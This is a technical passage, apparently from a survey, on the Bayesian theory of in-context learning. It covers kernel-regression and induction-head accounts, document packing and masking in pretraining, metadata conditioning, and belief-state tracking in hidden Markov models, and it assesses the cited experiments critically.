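The Bayesian theory specifies what a model should predict but not how a transformer computes it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that the model takes a weighted vote of the labels in the prompt:

ŷ = Σ_i y_i K(x, x_i) / Σ_i K(x, x_i)

The kernel K measures the similarity between the test input x and the example input x_i, so more similar examples get more weight in the vote. Attention also takes an average weighted by similarity, so a single attention layer could implement the vote.

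They start from Xie's mixture of HMMs and prove that the Bayesian prediction approaches such a vote as the number of examples, n, grows. One error term, which reflects the difference between text from the task and pretraining text in general, does not shrink with n. They argue that exact inference would need a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with the prompt, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. This argument is not decisive, because if the examples are nearly independent given θ, as in Xie's proof, their joint log-likelihood is approximately a sum of one term per example, and attention can combine many terms in one step.

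Han and colleagues tested the idea on film-review sentiment with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Each of its 28 layers has 16 parallel attention units, called heads, and the researchers computed a vote from each head's attention weights. The best head reproduced 86% or 89% of the model's predictions (the paper gives both figures). Across six tasks, the best head for each task reproduced between 63% and 86%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers picked the best of 448 heads and because two unrelated classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 86% would agree about 79% of the time on a two-label task. Showing that the model relies on these heads would require changing their attention and observing the effect on its answers.

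Kernel regression also explains robustness to random labels less well than the Bayesian theory does. A vote among random labels gives a random answer, whereas Bayesian inference can still identify the task from the inputs alone. Han's team acknowledge that their account does not explain this robustness or the effect of example order.

Induction heads offer a simpler mechanism. Olsson and colleagues described them in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) as attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If "Polish" followed "Curie" earlier in the text, such a head favors "Polish" after the next "Curie". The head acts like a cache of token pairs instead of single words. Wies and colleagues describe the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models as indirect. Han's team add that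 Olsson's team defined in-context learning as a fall in loss at later positions, which is broader than learning a task from examples.

Copying can be consistent with Bayesian inference. If θ is a table of transition probabilities with a Dirichlet prior, the exact prediction is a smoothed count of what has followed the current token, and an induction head could approximate this count. This prior would be much broader than one over a short list of known concepts. GINC's unseen concepts help to distinguish a model that counts transitions from one that chooses among known concepts. Sixty-four examples of ten tokens contain 576 transitions, enough for a network that counts them to make some progress on a new concept. The 4-layer transformer made none, so it had probably learned to choose among its five training concepts rather than to apply a general copying rule.

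## One source per document, packing and boundaries

Xie and colleagues generated GINC to fit their theory, so each document had a single concept throughout. Developers of real language models gather text from the web and cut it into sequences that fit their hardware. The theory explains what these models learn only if those sequences still look roughly like draws from a mixture.

### What the theory asks of the data

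The theory makes five demands on a training corpus:

- Each training sequence has one value of θ.
- That value stays the same throughout the sequence.
- If a sequence does contain several documents, the predictor can see where one ends and the next begins.
- Documents are long enough for their text to reveal θ.
- Many documents share each value of θ, so that a network can learn what each source is like.

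Ordinary documents often violate the first two, depending on what θ stands for.

| Text | What stays fixed | What changes | Visible boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article with quotations | topic, publication | speaker | usually, quotation marks |
| Forum thread | topic, site | author of each post | usually, user names or dates |
| Shop page built from a template | site, product | menu, description, legal notice | often lost when software extracts the text |
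| Encyclopedia page with many editors | topic, genre, house style | author, sometimes within a sentence | none |

One can always keep the assumption of one source per document by choosing a different θ. A forum thread has several authors, but it is also a single draw from a source of forum threads, and that source can include switches between authors. This makes the source more complicated, so the theory suits topic and genre better than authorship. Quotations add another difficulty because the original writer returns afterwards, so the predictor has to retain information about that writer. Hidden states that change within a document handle this more naturally.

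Document length is less of a problem. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of documents in CommonCrawl, a large public archive of web pages, exceed 2,000 tokens. But identifying one of a thousand equally likely sources takes only about ten bits of evidence, so 100 tokens are enough if each supplies a tenth of a bit. On a page built from a template, the first 100 tokens may be a menu and a cookie notice, which immediately identify the site but reveal very little about the topic.

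Whether enough documents share a θ also depends on what θ is. In DCLM, a filtered web corpus, 65% of the data comes from the most common 2% of web domains, each of which supplies more than about 100 documents (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*). The rest comes from sites with fewer documents. A network can't learn much about each of these sites separately, so it has to rely on what they share with others, such as genre.

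### How developers pack documents

Training hardware works best on sequences of one fixed length, such as 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. Filling up short documents with meaningless padding tokens would waste computation, so developers pack several documents into each sequence. The usual method has three steps:

1. Put the documents in random order and join them end to end.
2. Mark the end of each document with a separator token.
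3. Cut the resulting stream into pieces of equal length, wherever the cuts happen to fall.

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens are joined end to end and cut into sequences of 8. The cuts fall after tokens 8, 16 and 24, and each splits a different document, although only the 14-token document is too long to fit in one sequence.

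Their alternative, best-fit packing, first cuts only the documents that exceed the limit. In this example, that leaves pieces of 8, 7, 6, 5, 3 and 2 tokens. It then goes through the pieces from longest to shortest and puts each into the fullest sequence that still has room for it, or into a new sequence if none does. This gives four sequences, as before (8, 7, 6 + 2 and 5 + 3), with one token of padding. On a web corpus of about a billion documents, best-fit packing produced only 0.0024% more sequences of 2,048 tokens than the usual method.

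Ding and colleagues show why needless cuts do harm using a toy process that happens to be a two-source mixture. The first token of a document is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each later token repeats it with probability p. The first token therefore determines θ exactly, and the later tokens are noisy copies of it. Model A trains on whole documents, and Model B trains on documents whose first token has been split off into a separate sequence. Both models fit their training data perfectly.

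If a complete document begins with 1 and p is 0.9, Model A predicts another 1 with probability 0.9. Model B treats the opening 1 as one more noisy copy, which is exactly right for the fragments it trained on but wrong for a complete document. It therefore gives θ = 1 a posterior of only 0.9 and predicts another 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its expected loss on this prediction is 0.51 bits, compared with 0.47 for Model A. The gap closes as more tokens arrive, and sooner when p is high.

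The researchers then trained 13-billion-parameter models on text and 7-billion-parameter models on code. With 2,048-token sequences, best-fit packing raised the average reading comprehension score from 46.7% to 48.9%. On questions where the passage contradicts the well-known answer, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 51.0%. On one programming test, the share of generated programs that used an undefined name fell from 9.5% to 4.0%. The average score on tests of commonsense and stored knowledge rose only from 64.4% to 64.8%. One would expect this pattern, because cutting a document removes evidence from the context, which teaches a model to rely on context less, while widely known facts still appear in other documents.

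### What an ideal predictor does at a boundary

Suppose a stream consists of documents whose values of θ are independent draws from the prior. The context contains an old document, a separator, and the first few tokens y of a new document with variable θ′. Because the new document is independent of the old one, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ′ | old document, separator, y) = p(θ′) p(y | θ′) / p(y)

At a visible boundary, the ideal predictor stops using the old document and returns to the prior over θ, however certain it was about the old document's θ.

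If the boundary is invisible, the predictor has to allow for one everywhere. Let h be the probability that a new document begins at any given token, and let w(θ) be the posterior for the current source after the tokens so far. With probability 1 − h the next token comes from the same source, and with probability h it comes from a fresh draw. By the law of total probability, the weights for the next token are

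w′(θ) = (1 − h) w(θ) + h p(θ)

The predictor averages the sources' predictions using these weights, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule when the next token arrives. Text with separators between documents is the special case in which h is 1 immediately after a separator and 0 everywhere else.

The term h p(θ) limits the odds the predictor can assign to any one source. With the earlier sports and finance sources and h = 0.01, documents average 100 tokens. Even after a very long run of sports vocabulary, the odds that the next token comes from the sports source cannot exceed 0.995 to 0.005, or 199 to 1. Four occurrences of "market" in a row then make finance the more probable source. If the text had so far contained 20 more occurrences of "goal" than of "market", a predictor that assumes a single θ throughout would need 20 further occurrences of "market" to return to even odds.

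This calculation assumes that each source draws its tokens independently. In real text, a new document starts with an opening, such as a headline or "Dear", so the predictor also has to assign probabilities to the places where the document might have begun. Openings help it detect a change, and h then varies from token to token.

Invisible boundaries are also a problem for Xie's account of prompts. When "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" follows "Albert Einstein was German", the jump could be an odd continuation of the same document or the start of a new one. If the predictor infers a new document, it discards the evidence about the task. But the repeated task is evidence against a new document, because with a thousand equally likely tasks, a new document has only one chance in a thousand of having the same task. The single-document reading is therefore more probable if, leaving aside the task match,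 the jump within a document is less than a thousand times as improbable as a change of document followed by the same words.

### Masks that stop at the boundary

An ordinary causal mask lets each token attend to everything before it in the sequence, including unrelated documents. A document mask restricts attention to earlier tokens of the same document. For randomly packed text, the mask doesn't make an ideal predictor any worse, because it already ignores the earlier documents. If a mask improves a trained network, then without the mask, the earlier documents must have been affecting the network's predictions, or some of its training must have gone into learning to ignore them.

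In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from seven collections, including Wikipedia, books and code. They compared four arrangements: random documents, documents from one collection, similar documents found by a word-matching search, and a document mask. They measured in-context accuracy as the average over seven text-classification tasks.

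| Arrangement | Perplexity, 2,048-token window | In-context accuracy (%) | Perplexity, 8,192-token window | In-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 9.17 | 63.5 | 9.07 | 62.4 |
| One collection | 8.83 | 65.0 | 8.85 | 66.0 |
| Similar documents | 8.55 | 70.9 | 8.29 | 69.5 |
| Document mask | 8.41 | 70.5 | 8.08 | 71.2 |

Compared with random packing, the mask reduced loss by roughly 0.13 bits per token with the shorter window and 0.17 with the longer one. On code with the longer window, perplexity fell from 7.5 to 5.0, a reduction of about 0.6 bits per token. These gains are large for a change that would make no difference to an ideal predictor. Part of the perplexity gain may come from the test, which presented each document alone. The masked model had seen every document that way in training, while the other models had usually seen documents preceded by other text.

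Zhao's team also joined two unrelated documents with a separator and measured the attention between them. Even at the 256th token of the second document, models trained without a mask still directed 45–52% of their attention to the first. The first document also had 256 tokens, so attention spread evenly over the context would give about 50%. Attention weights must also sum to one, so a head assigns weight even when no token is useful. The perplexities are therefore better evidence of distraction than these attention shares.

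The mask result also suggests that, at this scale, in-context learning is learned from text within single documents. A document mask prevents a model from using one document to predict the next during training. The model trained this way still did better on prompts made of separate examples than the model that could use earlier documents in every training sequence.

Document masks were uncommon in open training software when Zhao's team wrote their paper. *FlashCP* (2026), a paper on efficient training, describes packing with document masks as widely adopted for large models with long contexts, and gives Llama 3 as an example. The mask's effect on training speed depends on the implementation. Zhao's team found that it slowed training by 4%, while Gao and colleagues trained a model 25% faster with one.

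Newer results mostly support the same conclusion. In *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean reasoning model, a small test model averaged 44.5% on benchmarks with a document mask and 43.4% with an ordinary one. The mask may matter more for diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens from the context on both sides, so the next document can interfere as well as the previous one. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports that the mask consistently improved such a model's performance and calls it more fundamental than the other techniques tried. The question is still open, though. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) examines whether packing might help a model combine facts, varying both the number of documents in a sequence and whether they can attend to one another.

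*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that nearly meets the theory's assumption of one document per context. Besides the mask, it restarts the position count at each boundary and leaves the first token of each document out of the loss. Leaving out that token makes sense because the network would have to predict it from the last position of the previous document. Long documents still have to be cut. The pipeline moves the cuts at random on each pass through the data and scatters the pieces, so many pieces begin in the middle of a document and the network has to infer θ from there.

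### Putting related documents together

Instead of hiding the earlier documents, a developer can make them informative. Let K(θ′ | θ) be the probability that a document with variable θ is followed by one with θ′. After a separator, the ideal predictor's weight for θ′ is

Σ_θ K(θ′ | θ) w(θ)

With random packing, K(θ′ | θ) equals the prior p(θ′), so the posterior over the previous document's θ doesn't help predict the next document. If similar documents follow one another, K puts more probability on values of θ′ close to θ, and the predictor should carry over much of what it has learned.

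Shi and colleagues ordered 235 million web documents by similarity. They represented each document as a vector, found its ten nearest neighbors, and built a path that moves from each document to its most similar unvisited neighbor. They then cut the path into sequences of 8,192 tokens. Every document appears once, so only the order of the data differs from standard training.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, average in-context accuracy on seven classification tasks rose from 66.0% to 71.3%, and reading comprehension rose from 37.6% to 43.2%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, the score rose from 10.5% to 21.9%. Recall of facts without a supporting text did not improve. The gains were larger when the documents were more closely related. In a smaller model, perplexity on Wikipedia was 8.2 with random documents, 7.9 with documents from the same broad cluster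 and 7.3 with nearest neighbors. But when near-duplicates stayed in the data, perplexity was 8.3, worse than with random order. A model can best predict a near-duplicate by copying the earlier document, so it learns little else from it.

Shi's team compared their method with random packing but not with a document mask, so some of the gain may come from removing distractions. Zhao's results suggest that much of it does. Grouping similar documents and masking gave almost the same in-context accuracy with the shorter window, and masking did better with the longer one. Grouping still did better on HotpotQA, scoring 14.5% against 12.6% for masking with the longer window. This is expected, since a masked model has never had to use one document to predict another.

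### Burstiness and parallel structures

A document variable makes words come in clusters, as "goal" did in the sports reports. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) call this burstiness, and in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* they tested whether it produces in-context learning. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labeled characters, then a ninth for the network to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label. The other sequences used random characters.

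The labels were the same throughout training, so a network could memorize them in its weights or copy them from the context. To test for copying, the researchers showed the network new characters with arbitrarily assigned labels. Copying improved as the share of bursty sequences grew, and as the number of character classes rose from 100 to 1,600 and then, with rotated and mirrored images, to 12,800. Memorization got worse at the same time. The two abilities coexisted best when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural languages.

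These findings only partly fit the Bayesian theory. When labels are fixed, no hidden variable determines them, and an ideal predictor that knew every label would not need the earlier labels in the sequence. The networks learned to copy because 1,600 associations are slow to memorize, which is a property of learning rather than of the training distribution. In some runs, they moved from copying back to memorizing as training continued. In another experiment, which is closer to the theory, the researchers gave each character several possible labels and used one of them consistently within a sequence. The choice of label is then a document variable that can be inferred only from the context, and in-context learning became stronger.

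Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, did not learn in context from the same data, although LSTMs had beaten transformers on GINC. This is probably because the tasks differ. GINC requires choosing among five familiar concepts, which takes little memory. Here the model must match a new character to one of eight earlier images, which attention is good at.

Burstiness alone does not explain Zhao's results either. Among the unmasked models, those trained on burstier sequences usually did better. But the masked model's sequences were about as bursty as those from a single collection, and with the shorter window its in-context accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 65.0% for the model trained on single-collection sequences.

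Chen and colleagues looked for a more specific pattern in ordinary text. In what they call a parallel structure, two phrases in the same context window follow a similar template, such as two entries in a list of books and their authors. They found that removing such phrases from the training data hurt in-context learning far more than removing random text. The theory predicts that this kind of data should matter, because one task θ produces several examples in a short stretch of text. Parallel structures also make prompts look less foreign to the training data, because an ordinary web page can contain something like a prompt.

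### Supplying θ as text

A developer can also write part of θ at the top of the document. Gao and colleagues put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They computed the loss only on the document's own tokens. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for standard training on the same number of tokens. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but Gao's team also found gains with other model sizes and corpora.

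Let u be the domain. Without it, the ideal prediction is

p(next | text) = Σ_u p(u | text) p(next | text, u)

A model shown the domain during training learns the last factor, what text from each site is like, but gets no practice at the other factor, inferring the site from the text. This explains why a model that saw domains throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without them, and why the final stage is necessary.

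Replacing each domain with a random string worked equally well, at 56.7%. The Bayesian theory easily explains this, because the names of the sources in a mixture are arbitrary and only the grouping of documents matters. Meaningful names are still useful for steering. A model answered 60.9% of commonsense questions correctly when "www.factmonster.com" came before the question, compared with 53.6% when the address of a forum known for offensive posts came before it.

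In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this method for drawbacks using artificial grammars. Each grammar has five levels, with two possible sets of rules at each level, so there are 32 grammars. Half of the training sequences began with labels for the rules at the first one, three or five levels, and the other half had none. The researchers then gave the networks the start of an unlabeled sentence and checked whether they completed it grammatically.

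| Levels labeled in training | Grammatical after 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 |

Probing the networks' activations gave similar results. After five tokens, the probes found information about the grammar in the network trained without labels, but almost none in networks trained with three or five labels. The difference had largely disappeared by 50 to 100 tokens. Higuchi's team conclude that training with labels makes a network worse at inferring the source from short contexts, because the network learns to rely on the labels, but helps once the context is long enough to make the source obvious.

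The probes support the first half of this conclusion, but the grammatical scores are harder to interpret. A sentence counted as correct even if it mixed both sets of rules at the same level, so the score doesn't measure whether the network had settled on one grammar. The networks' next-token losses on unlabeled text were also nearly identical at every position the researchers checked. At position 5, for example, the loss was 0.8867 with no labels and 0.8866 with five. Higuchi's team suggest that worse inference of the labels and better use of them cancel out, but the cancellation would have to be nearly exact at every position, which seems unlikely. More likely, the networks' predictions differ very little on ordinary sentences, and the large gap in grammatical accuracy arises only when a network continues from its own output.

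## Fixed document variables and changing hidden states

The speaker in a forum thread changes from post to post, so a model that predicts the thread has to infer a changing state. Evidence about such a state goes out of date, unlike evidence about a fixed θ, which stays valid to the end of the document. A model can therefore be good at inferring fixed variables and poor at tracking changing states, or the reverse.

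### Two update rules

For a fixed θ, the update for a new token x is Bayes' rule, as in the first section:

p(θ | context, x) ∝ p(θ | context) p(x | context, θ)

The factors accumulate, and a word in the first sentence still counts in full on page ten.

For a hidden Markov model, let A(s, s′) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and B(s, x) the probability that state s emits token x. The belief state is the posterior over the current state given the tokens so far. Write b⁻(s) for the belief just before a token arrives and b(s) for the belief just after. Statisticians call the following procedure filtering:

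1. Update the belief with the new token: b(s) ∝ b⁻(s) B(s, x).
2. Carry it forward to the next position: b⁻(s′) = Σ_s b(s) A(s, s′).

The prediction for the next token averages the states' predictions, weighted by the belief that has been carried forward.

Suppose the text in the earlier sports and finance example can switch between the two sources, staying with the same source with probability 0.9 at each token. If the belief in sports is 0.94, it falls to 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1, or about 0.85, before the next token arrives, because the text may have switched. The table compares the belief in sports for a fixed and a changing source. "Ordinary" words are equally likely under both sources.

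| Context | Fixed source | Changing source |
|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| goal twice | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| goal four times | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| goal four times, then ten ordinary words | 0.996 | 0.55 |

When the source can change, the belief never exceeds 0.965, no matter how often "goal" is repeated. The previous section's rule for invisible document boundaries is the special case in which every change redraws the source from the prior.

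Each ordinary word here multiplies the distance between the belief and 0.5 by 0.8, so after 20 words only about 1% of that distance is left. A predictor that used only the last 20 tokens would therefore do almost as well as the ideal one. But it would do badly when θ is fixed and each token gives only weak evidence about it, because it could never combine evidence from more than 20 tokens. A predictor that only counts words is ideal for fixed sources that draw words independently, but it does worse when the hidden state changes, because it gives a recent "goal" the same weight as an old one.

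### Tracking both at once

Formally, a fixed θ is a hidden state that stays the same from one token to the next with probability 1. Carrying the belief forward then leaves it unchanged, so the two rules are the same. If that probability is 0.999, the state has an 82% chance of lasting through a 200-token document, so treating it as fixed introduces little error. The difference between a fixed variable and a changing state therefore depends partly on how long the state lasts relative to the document.

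It is also one of structure, because θ often sets the rules by which the state moves. In the mixture of HMMs that Xie and colleagues used, the concept determines the transition probabilities. The ideal predictor for such a mixture needs the joint posterior w(θ, s), the probability of each combination of document variable and current state:

1. Update with the new token: w(θ, s) ∝ w⁻(θ, s) B_θ(s, x).
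2. Carry forward: w⁻(θ, s′) = Σ_s w(θ, s) A_θ(s, s′).

The sum runs over states but not over θ, because the state can change while θ is fixed throughout the document. Summing w over the states gives the posterior over θ, and summing it over θ gives the posterior over the state.

Keeping only these two totals would lose information. Suppose half of all documents are "sticky" and stay with the same source from one word to the next with probability 0.9, while the other half are "restless" and switch with probability 0.9. After a single "goal", the next word comes from the sports source with probability 0.74 in a sticky document and 0.26 in a restless one. The totals for document type and for the next word's source are both still 50-50. But a second "goal" would favor a sticky document by 1.8 to 1, and the predictor can calculate this only from the joint posterior. Counting words would not help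 either, because both kinds of document contain equal amounts of sports and finance in the long run.

The joint posterior can be very large. A thousand values of θ with 100 states each give 100,000 probabilities to update at every token, so a network trained on real text would have to approximate it.

### A topic, a narrator and a set of keys

An essay about a football club may begin with matches and end with debts. If θ is a fixed blend of sports and finance, the model will assign too much probability to words about matches in the final pages. If the topic is only a changing state, the model will favor financial words there but may lose track of which club the essay is about. The model needs both a fixed θ for the overall subject and a changing state for the topic of the current passage.

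Modeling a novel with two alternating narrators also requires both fixed document variables and a changing hidden state. The hidden state is who is narrating now, and the fixed variables are the two narrators' styles, which the predictor learns during the book. When the first narrator returns after 30 pages, the earlier evidence about her style becomes useful again. A predictor that had gradually discounted that evidence while the other narrator was speaking would have to relearn her style.

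An object's location stays the same until something moves it, so a belief about it should neither build up like evidence about θ nor fade like the belief about a randomly switching source. Suppose a story says that Anna put her keys in a drawer, mentions the drawer ten more times, and then says that she moved the keys to her coat. The report of the move outweighs all the earlier evidence. But if the story never reports a move, the belief should stay with the drawer, however long the story is.

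A slightly different form of HMM suits this case better. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use HMMs that emit each token during a transition. For each token x, a matrix T^(x) gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one state to another. If η is the belief written as a row of probabilities and **1** is a column of ones, the whole update is

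η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

Words that report a move can then shift the belief from the drawer to the coat, while other words leave it unchanged.

### How much a longer context can reveal

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, measure how much there is to learn from a context by its predictive information, which is the mutual information between the past and the future of a sequence. If S(N) is the entropy of N tokens, then N past tokens and N′ future ones share

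I(N, N′) = S(N) + S(N′) − S(N + N′)

In the mutual information between a text and its continuation, any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to length cancels out. Only the part that grows more slowly remains, so most of the information in a long text does not help predict what follows.

If θ consists of K continuous parameters, the information that a context of length N carries about an unlimited future grows as (K/2) log₂ N bits, because the posterior for each parameter has a width proportional to 1/√N. Making the context four times longer halves the width, which adds one bit per parameter. For a coin with an unknown bias, 10,000 flips therefore carry 3.3 bits more about the future than 100 flips.

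In a finite HMM with known rules, the past adds no information about the future once the current state is known. The predictive information therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the state, which is at most about 6.6 bits for 100 states, however long the context.

Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, put the two cases together:

I[past; future] = I[past; future | θ] + I[past; future; θ]

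The term conditioned on θ is the information the past gives about the future when θ is already known, and it is bounded for finite HMMs. The other term is the information that past and future share because both depend on θ. All the logarithmic growth comes from this second term, and that growth requires a continuous θ. If θ has a thousand equally likely values, the second term is again limited to about ten bits.

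Sources other than a hidden θ can also produce logarithmic growth, so the growth alone does not show that a hidden θ exists. Bialek and his co-authors show that if long-range correlations remain once the parameters are known, they can also add a logarithmic term, and the measure cannot separate the two. Their example is a chain of magnets, which in some cases can be described equally well as distant magnets influencing each other or as all of them responding to one shared field. Crutchfield and Marzen add that some processes at the onset of chaos show logarithmic growth although they are ergodic. They therefore reject the view that the growth reflects a universal law of learning.

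### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in the activations of small transformers. The rules of each HMM were the same in every training sequence, so the networks had no θ to infer, only a changing hidden state.

Mess3 is an HMM with three states and three letters. Under its published probabilities, each state has a 90% chance of staying the same at each step and an 85% chance of producing its own letter. A belief about the current state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter moves the point, and the points that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal pattern.

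The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on this source with a context of ten tokens. Each layer reads and adds to a running vector of 64 numbers called the residual stream. The researchers fitted a linear map from this vector to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the center of the triangle. The fit improved steadily during training, so the network's random initialization doesn't explain it.

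Mess3 is a fairly easy test, though, because one can compute the belief from the next-letter probabilities. A network that encoded only its own output might pass. The other HMM produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It is a more informative test because an ideal predictor passes through 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

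Here no single layer, not even the final one, contained the beliefs, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered them. The distances between the recovered beliefs closely followed the distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95) and followed the differences in next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This comparison somewhat favors the beliefs, since the researchers had fitted the map to them. The important result is that the network kept distinctions it did not need for its current prediction.

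Such distinctions can matter a few tokens later. A recurrent network must keep them in memory or lose them, but a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai's team present this part of their explanation as a hypothesis. A transformer also doesn't have to encode the beliefs linearly. They cite one with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task without doing so. They did not test whether their own networks use the encoding to perform Bayesian updates.

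Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with an HMM of four states and 64 tokens. After n tokens, a linear probe recovered the belief about the state at position n + 1, which is the belief needed to predict the next token, with 91% accuracy. Accuracy was 60% when the probe's target was instead the state that the Viterbi algorithm assigns to that position. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely path of states from the whole sequence, including tokens the network had not yet read. Accuracy rose to 81% when the network had read one more token, so part of the gap reflects missing information.

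These experiments are good evidence that small transformers represent a changing state, but they do not test whether a network accumulates evidence about θ. Zhang's team found a posterior over a fixed θ in the rectangle experiment described in the first section, but those networks were trained separately for that task. Shai's team suggest that a language model has to work out both which kind of user is writing and what state that user's text is currently in.

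### People and objects in stories

The states of people and objects in a story are closer to what readers ordinarily encounter than the states of three-letter HMMs are. Li, Nye and Andreas studied them in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). Zhang and colleagues cite that paper as showing that language models' embeddings capture "world states".

Experiments that probe for such states have to rule out a simpler explanation. After "Anna put the keys in the drawer", a probe that outputs "drawer" may only be detecting the last place mentioned near the keys. A better test would include sentences such as "she thought of moving them to her coat", which mention a new place but leave the keys where they are. Passing this test would still show only that the network tracks a changing state. The network might track every object correctly without representing the story's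 genre or author.

The number of possible states also grows quickly. Ten objects that can each be in ten places have ten billion possible arrangements, and a full belief state assigns a probability to each. A network could store a separate belief for each object instead, but would lose connections between them, such as the knowledge that Anna took either the keys or the purse. Shai and colleagues raise the same problem for board games and natural language, where the full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so networks must compress it if they represent it at all.

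### Learning curves for mixed sources

In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) study fixed document variables. They treat each value of θ as an ergodic component and argue that a predictor with minimal loss must improve as it infers which component generated the sequence. Like Olsson's team, they use "in-context learning" to mean this fall in loss along the sequence.

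In the main experiment, each training sequence came from one of N coins, with biases evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Trained transformers' losses closely matched the ideal values over contexts of about 100 tokens, provided a special token marked the start of the sequence. The extra loss from not knowing the coin eventually shrinks exponentially when there are few coins, but with very many it shrinks as 1/(2ℓ) nats after ℓ flips, so doubling the context halves it. Bialek's predictive information grows at this same 1/(2ℓ) rate when K is 1.

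The theory also predicts a temporary increase in loss. Suppose the coins have biases of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the sequence comes from the fair one. Before the first flip, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is correct. After one head it gives 0.58, and its expected loss rises from 1 to 1.02 bits. Either result of the first flip raises the probability of one of the biased coins, and the predictor needs more flips to correct this. The loss on a sequence from one value of θ therefore depends on which other values were in the training data.

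The researchers also built a source with two kinds of sequence, one in which "Mr." is always followed by "Wonka" and one in which it is always followed by "Dursley". The first "Wonka" or "Dursley" in a sequence fully reveals θ, and a trained transformer's predictions were uncertain before it and confident afterwards. A recurrent network reached almost the same loss, though the researchers say it cannot form induction heads, so similar losses can come from different mechanisms.

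Loss curves also can't be used to tell whether a variable is fixed or changing. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on a two-state HMM called the Even process, in which the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. A predictor can't be sure whether it is halfway through a pair of 1s until the first 0 arrives, but after that it can keep track exactly. The extra loss shrinks exponentially, as it does with a few coins, even though no θ varies between sequences. A source of matching parentheses produced a power-law curve, also without a θ. The coin experiment supports inference about θ because the researchers knew that only θ was hidden. A similar curve for ordinary text could come from either mechanism, and the researchers expect both to operate there. They measured losses and did not probe the activations.

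### Pretrained models on HMM data

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave HMM sequences to Qwen and Llama models without further training. The models therefore had to infer both the HMM's transition and emission probabilities, which were fixed but unknown and so serve as a θ, and its current state, which kept changing.

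The study covered 234 HMM settings with 2 to 64 states and symbols, and 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols per setting. The researchers varied the entropy of the HMMs and how quickly the influence of past states fades. They measured this fading by the factor by which the gap between a belief and its long-run average is multiplied at each step when no evidence arrives. This factor is 0.8 in the sports and finance example and ranged from 0.5 to 0.99 in their tests.

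They compared the models' accuracy with that of the Viterbi algorithm given the true probabilities. They call this the theoretical optimum, which is not quite right because Viterbi commits to a single path, while the ideal predictor averages over states. The models came close to Viterbi's accuracy when entropy was low and forgetting was fast. When entropy was high and forgetting was slow, they converged late or not at all, although Viterbi also did worse there. In an example with eight states and eight symbols, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than both n-gram counts and Baum–Welch, the standard algorithm for fitting an HMM.

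The models' successes are weak evidence that they track a hidden state. Dai and colleagues found that when forgetting is fast, a predictor that knows the true probabilities but sees only the last symbol does almost as well as Viterbi. A model could therefore come close to Viterbi by learning a fixed table of which symbols tend to follow each symbol. This requires inferring θ but not maintaining a belief about the hidden state. The models beat n-gram counts, which suggests that they did something more, but they may only have estimated such tables better from limited data. State tracking would help most when single symbols are ambiguous and the state lasts long enough to average over several of them, and the models struggled in roughly these conditions.

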